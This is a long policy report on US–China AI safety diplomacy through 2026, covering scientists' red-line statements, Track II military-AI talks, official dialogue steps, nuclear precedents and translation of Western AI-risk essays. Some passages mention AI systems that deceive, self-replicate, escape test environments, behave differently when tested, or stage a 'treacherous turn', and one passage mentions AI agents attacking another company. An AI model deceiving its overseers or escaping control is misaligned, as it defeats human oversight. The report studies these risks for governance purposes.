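| Prepare for AI emergencies (September 2024) | Xi called for early warning and emergency response in April 2025 | Weak: Zhang Jun had used similar language in 2023 |
| Recognise other countries' safety frameworks (September 2024) | The 2025 action plan proposes mutually recognised safety tests | Possible |
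| Require a safety case for the most capable models (September 2024) | No known counterpart | None visible |
| Filter dangerous biological data (April 2026) | TC260 recommended this in September 2025 | None visible: TC260 published first |
| Agree by law to test and delay dangerous models (April 2026) | No known counterpart | None visible |

The action plan in the table is the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Its proposal on testing is the closest match to a distinctive idea in an IDAIS statement. But countries have long recognised each other's product tests to make trade easier, so the drafters could have drawn on that practice instead. AI Safety in China also notes that the World AI Conference issued the plan, not the central government, and that no agency has been publicly assigned to carry it out.

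IDAIS and Chinese officials have both used the idea of a "global public good", but to support different policies. IDAIS applied it to AI *safety*, to argue that every country should pay for research that protects everyone. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that AI itself should be an international public good, meaning that poorer countries should share in the technology. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理* (2026), Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, used the idea in Li Qiang's sense in March 2026 on a panel with Xue Lan. Li Meng also said that people must prevent AI from acquiring the ability to escape human control. The panel was part of a forum run by a research centre of China's cabinet, so Xue's presence shows that an IDAIS signatory can speak at a government-run policy forum, but not that he changed anyone's mind there.

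It is also hard to tell whether the scientists influenced China's position on cyber risks. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned in July that frontier models could threaten critical infrastructure, three months after the scientists gave the same warning in London. But Anthropic had announced its Mythos model that spring, which gave Chinese officials enough reason to worry even without the London statement.

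Developers and laboratories offer better evidence than official texts. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, two months before his company, Zhipu, signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The dialogue may have prepared Zhipu to sign, but ByteDance's head of research had also signed in Beijing, and ByteDance did not join the Seoul commitments. Other motives could also explain Zhipu's signature. As a start-up, it had reasons to want an international reputation, and the summit's hosts had reasons to want a Chinese company among the signatories.

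The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement. A year later, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. It sets red lines for self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, cyberattack, and biological and chemical weapons. These correspond to four of the five Beijing prohibitions. The laboratory then tested 18 models against the red lines. The framework is probably the closest match to an IDAIS statement in later Chinese work, and several of the laboratory's researchers had signed IDAIS statements. But Western developers had already published similar frameworks, and Concordia AI notes the resemblance in its own publication, AI Safety in China.

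Scientists can sign a joint statement without committing their institution to its view. Two CAICT staff signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, including Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, yet CAICT's report a few months later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. What Wei Kai heard in Shanghai may have contributed to CAICT's decision to add a frontier safety category to its benchmark in February 2026.

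Some people close to the subject are more confident that the dialogues have an effect. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says that statements such as those from Oxford and Beijing "have informed" later official negotiations. But a text can inform negotiators without leading them to concede anything. The Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA, a body that some of the same scientists helped to found, suggests that safety ideas can spread "naturally" between political systems. That may well be true, but it would also make the dialogues' own effect harder to identify, since papers, conferences and news about AI incidents spread the same ideas.

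### Statements and reports beyond IDAIS

Scientists had signed joint texts before IDAIS. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement was a single sentence that people could sign online without meeting, and it made no proposals to governments. Zhang and Zeng both signed the Oxford statement five months later.

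The International AI Safety Report takes a different approach, in which experts try to agree on evidence and leave policy to governments. Bengio chairs it, and the British government supports its production. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang and Zeng among its authors and advisers. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported over 100 experts who contributed. Stephen Clare, the lead writer, told the newspaper that the purpose was "to build a shared evidence base".

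Beijing commits to less by joining an agreed summary of evidence than by accepting a red line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any adviser or supporting government, so China could take part without accepting any of its conclusions. China's participation is therefore easier to obtain, but it is also weaker evidence of its views. The report could still matter to technical staff. TC260 relied on this sort of evidence in its 2026 framework, although it cites industry as the source.

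Experts meeting in Singapore have tried to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among many technical problems. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and the contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei. Pan Xudong, the Fudan contributor, had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Huawei, which helps write TC260's frameworks, had no signatories at the first four IDAIS meetings, so a research meeting reached a company that the more political dialogue had missed.

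Chinese scientists also warn American politicians about AI risks. In April 2026 Xue Lan joined Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and fellow IDAIS signatory, at a public meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes a joint warning and a call for international cooperation. Chinese officials may doubt that Washington would ever restrain its own companies, but they have more reason to listen to these scientists if Americans are hearing the same warning.

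### The nuclear precedent

The Beijing red lines statement compares AI with nuclear weapons and notes that scientists and governments coordinated during the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay on the Venice proposals, credits the Pugwash conferences with influence on arms treaties. The conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They kept discussing weapons tests, missile defences and verification while their governments barely trusted each other.

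*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case for the influence of such dialogues, using Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews. In one of its examples, American scientists in the 1960s argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd, since a defence seemed harmless by definition, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that strictly limited such systems. In another, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, and the following year Soviet scientists let American seismologists place instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the objection that nobody could verify a ban.

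Evangelista attributes these successes, and the long failures between them, to the concentration of power at the top of the Soviet state. Foreign scientists and their Soviet allies could spend years without changing policy, but once a leader took up their idea, the state could act on it fast because opponents had few ways to resist. When Soviet politics became more open in the late 1980s, scientists found it easier to be heard, but so did the generals and weapons builders who disagreed with them.

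China's system resembles the earlier Soviet one in this respect, so ten years of apparent failure would not prove a dialogue useless. Its value might lie in having informed people ready when a leader wants a new policy. But this argument can be used to defend any dialogue that has achieved nothing. Evangelista could test it because the Soviet archives opened. No comparable Chinese records on AI are available, so historians cannot yet trace an idea from a meeting in Shanghai to Xi.

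China's own record on nuclear weapons is a closer comparison. Chinese scientists mostly stayed away from Pugwash from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s. In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences began regular talks on arms control with a group of Chinese scientists, including some from the nuclear weapons programme. In the mid-1990s American weapons laboratories also began technical exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, on topics such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material. China had few arms control specialists when the talks started, and these contacts helped it train more.

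In September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. This was a real concession, because China had carried out only 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and so had less data for maintaining or improving its weapons without further explosions. It had bargained hard, and until June it was still asking for an exception for "peaceful" explosions. It conducted its last test at the end of July. Like the United States, it has not ratified the treaty.

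Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, asked whether such changes meant that China had learned or merely adapted. A government *learns* when its beliefs change, for example when it comes to believe that restraint can make it safer. It *adapts* when it keeps its beliefs and goals but changes tactics because the consequences have changed. In a 1996 article, published before China signed the test-ban treaty, Johnston found that Chinese arms control policy looked more like adaptation. In *Social States* (2008), he explained the test-ban decision largely by China's concern for its standing. Most countries wanted the treaty, and China did not want to be seen as blocking it.

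The scientists therefore played a smaller part than enthusiasts claim. They helped create a group of Chinese experts who understood the treaty and could tell their leaders what China would give up under it. But the decision itself seems to have depended more on international pressure than on anyone changing their mind. Adapting to that pressure was still enough to stop the nuclear tests. Similarly, someone who only wants Chinese developers to test for dangerous capabilities doesn't need Beijing to sincerely believe in the danger, as long as others are watching. A government that has only adapted to pressure will stop once they no longer are.

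Ding Xuexiang gave his warning about AI at Davos, and Xi made his main remarks on loss of control at an international conference, so both were addressing international audiences. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tries to allow for this by leaving out international declarations and comparing 44 American and Chinese documents written mainly for readers at home. It finds at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The agreement is strongest on less dramatic subjects, such as telling users how a system works and making it reliable. The lead author works for the Safe AI Forum, and the study was designed to find topics for dialogue. The documents were collected in April 2024, so the study cannot show whether later meetings brought the two countries closer.

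The nuclear contacts also showed that politics in the West can end exchanges between scientists. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchanges ended. The academy's talks had avoided the hands-on work between weapons laboratories that made those exchanges both useful and politically vulnerable. The talks continued, and in 2008 the two sides published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in English and Chinese.

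The nuclear scientists had an easier task in two ways. Their governments owned the weapons, whereas companies build most frontier AI, so engineers at those companies would still have to carry out any promise Beijing made. The test-ban scientists could also contribute to a treaty that governments were already negotiating. IDAIS calls for international agreements that no government is negotiating, and official talks on AI have so far dealt with different, narrower matters.

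### Who gets invited

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part in the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" about AI safety and red lines. This is less surprising given who attended. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had helped convene the series, and Zhang and Zeng Yi had signed the extinction statement the year before. Participants who already held these views did not need a dialogue to persuade them, and a joint statement from such a group is weak evidence of what other Chinese experts think.

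Conversely, Beijing may let certain people attend because it considers them safe to send. Fu Ying spent her career as a diplomat, and Xue Lan has advised the science ministry. *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, a news report reposted on Slashdot, describes the presence of Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting as a sign of tacit official approval. Such approval is useful because a scientist who meets foreigners against the government's wishes will not advise it for long. But it also means that the government may be using the meetings to look responsible without changing its policies.

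If the Chinese scientists already agreed with their foreign counterparts, the dialogue did not change their minds, but it may have given them famous allies, fresh evidence and a text to show to officials. That was much of what Pugwash did for its Soviet members. If they came mainly to represent the government, they could explain its views to foreigners but had little reason to argue with it when they returned. The same person can play both roles to some extent, as Fu Ying probably does.

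The signature lists give some idea of whether IDAIS is reaching new people. Of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai, eight had not signed any of the three earlier statements. These eight included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, and both signatories from CAICT. Their signatures are a better sign than another one from Yao. But nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or the CAC signed at any of the first four meetings.

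Before the London meeting, the organisers kept working with people they already knew. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that Fynn Heide, the head of the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Yao's college in March 2026 to discuss safety research. Such visits maintain trust, and Yao's connections are useful, but the visits reach nobody new unless he brings colleagues who are not yet interested in AI safety.

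Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo, is the best-placed Chinese scientist to have spoken publicly about loss of control, but he appears on none of the first four lists. According to AI Safety in China, he had not spoken publicly about frontier risks before his warning in July 2025. He may have talked to colleagues who had attended IDAIS, read the same research they had, or reached the conclusion on his own.

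## Do unofficial security talks lead to agreements between governments?

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI in private since 2019, and the two governments have since adopted some of the same ideas. The closest match is a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that the experts' talks led to even this statement. When the governments agreed to talk about AI again in 2026, American alarm over models that could hack was probably the main reason.

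Most participants in these talks are former officials, retired officers and security scholars, unlike the computer scientists of IDAIS. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in one series, says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time to discuss a single problem for 100 hours. He says experts can do this for them and try out ideas while both governments keep "total deniability". But deniability also makes influence hard to trace, because an official who uses an idea from the talks has no reason to say where it came from.

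### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented talks are between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua. After CISS held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, Brookings staff asked Fu whether the two countries could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, describes this in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public Brookings event. The teams first met in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by February 2026, mostly in third countries or online. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, funded the talks.

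Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, was worried about an arms race between the two leading AI powers. With so little contact between them, a misunderstanding could start a war that neither wanted. He hoped that rules would take hold between these two countries first and then spread to others, as he thinks rules on nuclear weapons did.

Both sides kept the talks confidential for more than a year. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) was the first public account. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings. The two teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They had also discussed putting some targets off limits and banning attacks on the data used to train weapons. The Chinese experts proposed grading weapons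 by five levels of autonomy. Allen stressed that the experts did not necessarily speak for their governments.

In the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful memos were the ones on how AI systems fail. If each side thinks the other is unaware of these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons, both have a reason to neglect safety. The Americans could use the Chinese memos to answer people at home who made this argument about China.

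Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the American and Chinese teams, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. She left the countries unnamed so that either could have been at fault. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side to see how an accident might escalate. The two teams also took turns writing scenarios, which showed what each feared most.

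The experts soon found that they used the same words differently, so they began a glossary, first published in August 2024. It compares definitions from each government's agencies without seeking wording both could accept. Since then, the terms have focused more on catastrophic risk. In February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025). They worked on the meaning of "loss of control" in Dubai that November and again in Munich in February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026) reports that the more than 40 participants in Munich also discussed misuse of AI by non-state actors and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security.

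At the Brookings event, after five years of private talks, Xiao said that the experts had come to understand and trust each other, but that political tension had limited their progress and new sanctions made the talks harder. Schneider added that the United States had published policies on military AI, but that the Americans were still waiting for Chinese equivalents.

### Other channels

Several other series of talks cover similar topics. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) comes from the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, in which former officials and experts discussed AI and semiconductors and drew up recommendations for their governments. "Track 1.5" talks include both serving officials and outside experts. One such series, with the Asia Society on the American side, had AI on its agenda in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's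 *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The Grandview Institute and the British mediation group Inter Mediate run talks on nuclear stability that include AI, with support from CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation.

A series of US-China talks that met in Thailand in May 2024 shows how unofficial talks can reach a government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to discuss the results with them afterwards. One member, Jack Shanahan, had been the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. An earlier exercise imagined that a faulty algorithm had caused a weapon to kill another country's pilot, and the participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident. A former senior US official in the group said this persuaded the Chinese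 side that broad principles were not enough. The group then drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

### From refusal to a failed meeting

The official record is short, and its latest entry rests on one American official's spoken account:

| Date and place | Outcome | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI | Public endorsement by both leaders |
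| May 2024, Geneva | First official meeting on AI | Separate statements, no agreement |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statement, no formal agreement |
| May 2026, Beijing | A new official dialogue on AI | Chinese announcement and American spoken remarks |
| September 2026, Washington | The dialogue is set up, with a channel for AI incidents | Announcements by the governments |
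| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI | American spoken remarks |

Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials initially gave the first of these steps the "cold shoulder". They were unhappy with American export controls on advanced chips and with being asked to discuss safety in the middle of a competition. The Americans kept raising the idea, and Beijing eventually saw that the rest of the world expected leadership from the two powers and that talking had little downside. Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over".

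He credits official persistence and doesn't mention unofficial talks. But the anonymous former official in the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit without Track II dialogues, because officials had to become comfortable with a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. Both accounts could be true. However, the American government was already keen, so the preparation would have mattered most in Beijing, and the only witness is an American who took part in the talks. If Gewirtz is right about Beijing's reasons, Beijing adapted to a new situation without necessarily changing its mind about AI.

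The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, but say the meeting was about military uses of AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, both delegations probably had too little technical expertise.

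Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast. He said the diplomats had not prepared it, so the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. A few weeks earlier, Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team in the dialogue with Tsinghua, had suggested topics in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, including human oversight of military AI, cyberattacks on infrastructure, AI assistance with dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes. After nine rounds with Tsinghua, the experts could suggest topics to their governments, but they had no means of making the two delegations agree on an agenda beforehand.

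### The nuclear statement

The Lima statement is the most likely success of the unofficial talks. Seven months earlier, Hass and Kahl had written that both teams agreed humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl later said he was proud that the two presidents had endorsed this principle. The timing suggests influence more strongly here than for most IDAIS proposals, which often resembled earlier statements by Chinese officials.

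But the American government had already adopted a similar rule for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it didn't need Brookings to suggest the principle. It is less clear why Beijing agreed to say the same thing in public. The experts may have helped by showing American officials that their Chinese counterparts would accept such a statement, but Kahl's only evidence is that the experts agreed first. The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, instead credits the Geneva meeting, which had seemed to have failed.

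The statement may also have changed very little. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already wanted humans to control nuclear launches for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and that they had only to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, neither government gave anything up by making the statement.

The wording also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still lead a human to make a disastrous decision. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests breaking these systems down step by step to find red lines that both countries could accept, and sees Track II talks as a way to build expert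 consensus for official ones. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons again in Dubai, according to Tsinghua CISS's account of the 13th round (2025), but by then the experts were following their governments, building on the Lima statement.

### Why the governments started talking again

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US government became the reluctant side. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety, which ruled out a dialogue on it. The Geneva channel lapsed, but the Brookings–Tsinghua talks continued, with three more rounds before the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026.

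The experts kept talking throughout, so something else must have moved the American government from contempt to interest within weeks. Gewirtz points to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and was too dangerous to release publicly. The administration then realised that such abilities already existed and that the United States was vulnerable to them. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed this danger in Munich three months earlier, but after the Mythos announcement officials didn't need a think tank to point it out.

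Beijing's motives this time are less clear. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk before the summit that he had heard conflicting reports about the Chinese reaction to Mythos, with some officials treating it as one more cyber problem while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. He had the impression that the Americans were pushing the subject. But China's foreign ministry announced the planned dialogue, and Asia Society noted some weeks later that Washington had issued no matching statement.

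The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Bessent was already leading. He listed the dialogue, trade and investment as the summit's three main achievements. The trade negotiations explain who negotiated the dialogue and when, but there is no public sign that either side made a trade concession to get it. Singer opposes any exchange of chips for safety promises and says Washington rejected one in 2024.

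The leaders' own wishes also mattered. According to Sun, both governments said after a 2025 summit in Busan, South Korea, months before Mythos, that they would pursue cooperation on AI. Hass points out that when Trump and Xi announced a dialogue in May, they also gave their officials a deadline, because another summit was due in September. Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but he didn't tell reporters that the dialogue had been established until 20 September, four months later.

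On balance, Mythos best explains the change in Washington. Xi wanted to appear responsible and had little to lose by talking, which is enough to explain Beijing's decision, whether or not hacking alarmed officials there. The unofficial talks may have made it easier for Beijing to agree, because Chinese experts had already discussed these risks with Americans and found it politically safe.

### The incident channel and Shenzhen

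Before the September summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry also announced a China–US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November.

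Unofficial participants had proposed something similar. In May Xiao Qian had called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, warning that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for an attack. Participants in the war games and the exercise with the dead pilot had explored the same danger. But hotlines are an old idea, and officials had just seen what an AI incident could look like when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The talks probably helped Chinese experts explain the proposal at home, but Washington would probably have made it without them.

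Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first between the two countries for managing an AI crisis, and that it would work without trust because both sides need only admit they are vulnerable. It would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. It would be useless if nobody answered, and in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that the plan leaves out companies, although a developer may well be the first to know that its model has escaped.

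The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

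The evidence for this agreement is Bessent's spoken account. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the meeting. Bessent did not say which actions count as major or what a human has to do to be "involved". An officer who approves an attack planned by an AI system might satisfy the agreement. Fu and Allen's teams had reached a similar principle in 2020 and then spent years comparing what "human control" means to each side, but Bessent's account includes none of that detail.

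### Diplomats and engineers

The Geneva talks failed because of what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap", which remains. In both countries, most of the people who can test a frontier model have no power over it, and the people with power cannot test it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the leading companies' models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. The Treasury leads the dialogue because it leads on trade, but it has seldom had a major role in AI policy, and Bessent has a small staff.

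China's foreign ministry speaks for the country abroad but cannot give orders to the CAC, the economic planners or the military. CnAISDA, the network that represents China to foreign safety institutes, does not test models, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, so its presence at talks would be awkward. A more senior delegation would not be enough. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who would bring authority but could turn a technical exchange into a political one. They want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts.

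Unofficial talks can supply some of the missing knowledge. The foreign ministry already relies on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. Asia Society considers the Chinese scientists who talk to Western colleagues the most likely source of technical expertise and trust for official talks. Experts can also find out in advance whether the other side is preparing to discuss model testing or export controls, which would have been useful before the Geneva talks.

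An article on the website China-US Focus criticises Track II talks on AI for including few technical specialists or people from industry, since most participants have worked in foreign policy or the military. People with that background can compare definitions of "loss of control", but the next questions are harder. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan would like the official dialogue to cover how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a test environment that it can't escape. Only people who test models can discuss these questions, and even they would have to be careful, because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it.

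By mid-2026 American officials, including those at CAISI, had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety community, according to Asia Society. The new official dialogue could change that. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at an October event that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top". With that permission, engineers who have stayed away from unofficial talks might join them. The official dialogue could therefore help the unofficial talks more than they helped it.

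## What does translation achieve, and where do language and access get in the way?

A translated essay can reach a million people, compared with the few dozen who attend a dialogue. Western writing on AI risk already has a large readership in China, mainly because Chinese media translate and summarise it on their own initiative. Translation from Chinese is slower and depends on a few small teams, so Western advocates often rely on Chinese texts that are outdated or that they have misunderstood.

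### Western writing in Chinese

The early translations owed much to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on the movement's online forum, says that people who were interested in effective altruism and worked on China helped to get two books translated. The books were Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, about making AI serve human preferences, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival.

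In a 2022 reply to jskatt's *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI wrote that two leaders of Chinese AI research, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, had endorsed the Chinese edition of Russell's book, and that Zhang had discussed it with Russell at a major Chinese conference. The endorsements show that influential people took the book seriously, but not how many others read it. Concordia AI had also held what Ng called China's first lecture series on AI alignment, with Max Tegmark among the speakers, and had translated several texts to publicise it.

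Another reply in the same discussion argued that translators should begin with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Otherwise, a Chinese student who became interested in the subject would have few or no ways to study it step by step.

By 2024 Chinese institutions were translating such work themselves. That May, *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue Lan and others. A week later Xue's school at Tsinghua put a full Chinese translation on its website, under the heading *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

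The best figures on readership come from Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and discussions about four American essays:

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources found | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | The US should keep its lead through a huge state project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
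| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | A US–China race could end in disaster | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, which defences can reduce | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

These estimates rest on view counts, which may include the same person several times. Still, the response was serious. Some 85% of the sources reported the essays without taking a side, and the best summaries came from AI Era and Synced, which each have millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat. There was little state-affiliated coverage, though a state news outlet picked up two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Readers were probably more often engineers, investors and enthusiasts than officials.

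Chinese editors also changed the essays they translated. US-China competition is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published nearly all of "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff attributes these changes mostly to the editors' own choices, since the originals are freely accessible in China.

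The cuts may have helped the rest of the argument circulate. But they also let a Chinese reader learn why Amodei fears losing control of AI without learning why he wants to keep advanced chips from China. A reader who later reads his policy proposals may be surprised.

Duff's findings suggest that a funder would add little by paying to translate a famous essay, because Chinese outlets will probably translate it within days. Funding could make more difference for a course or a testing manual, which lacks the mass audience that would attract a commercial publisher.

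### The Huang and Gao article

The clearest trace of imported ideas among Chinese policy advisers is a 2021 article on the risks of AGI by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and five colleagues. Huang is a Peking University professor who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Gao directs a major laboratory. Both sat on a committee that advises on national AI policy. The article was part of an advisory project for the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

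Much of the paper follows *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The authors borrow his idea of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist. They also describe his four ways of giving an AI safe motives: write the rules directly, limit its ambitions, start from a system whose motives are already acceptable, or specify a process for working out the right standards. They warn that if AI began to improve itself explosively, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They complain that Chinese researchers pay too little attention to AGI safety and recommend studying the debate abroad.

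The article doesn't prove that translators brought these ideas to China. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang had written in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could surpass people, though he was mostly hopeful about it then. He and Gao could also read the Western texts in English.

It also doesn't prove that the authors had a worked-out position. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the article as meandering and sometimes confused. One passage presents evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate rules and keep the best, as a feasible way to give AI human values. The article then describes reproducing them this way as extremely difficult and as requiring the simulation of an entire brain.

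The effect on policy is even harder to establish. Gao, whose name is on the article, briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, three years before it came out, so the briefing is not evidence of the article's influence. The science ministry's norms on human control followed the article by a few months, but another committee wrote them, and human control is too general an idea to trace to a single text.

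Since the paper, Huang and Gao have had mixed records on AI safety. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, then said it would be better to build stronger defences. His academy has not become a major producer of safety research. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

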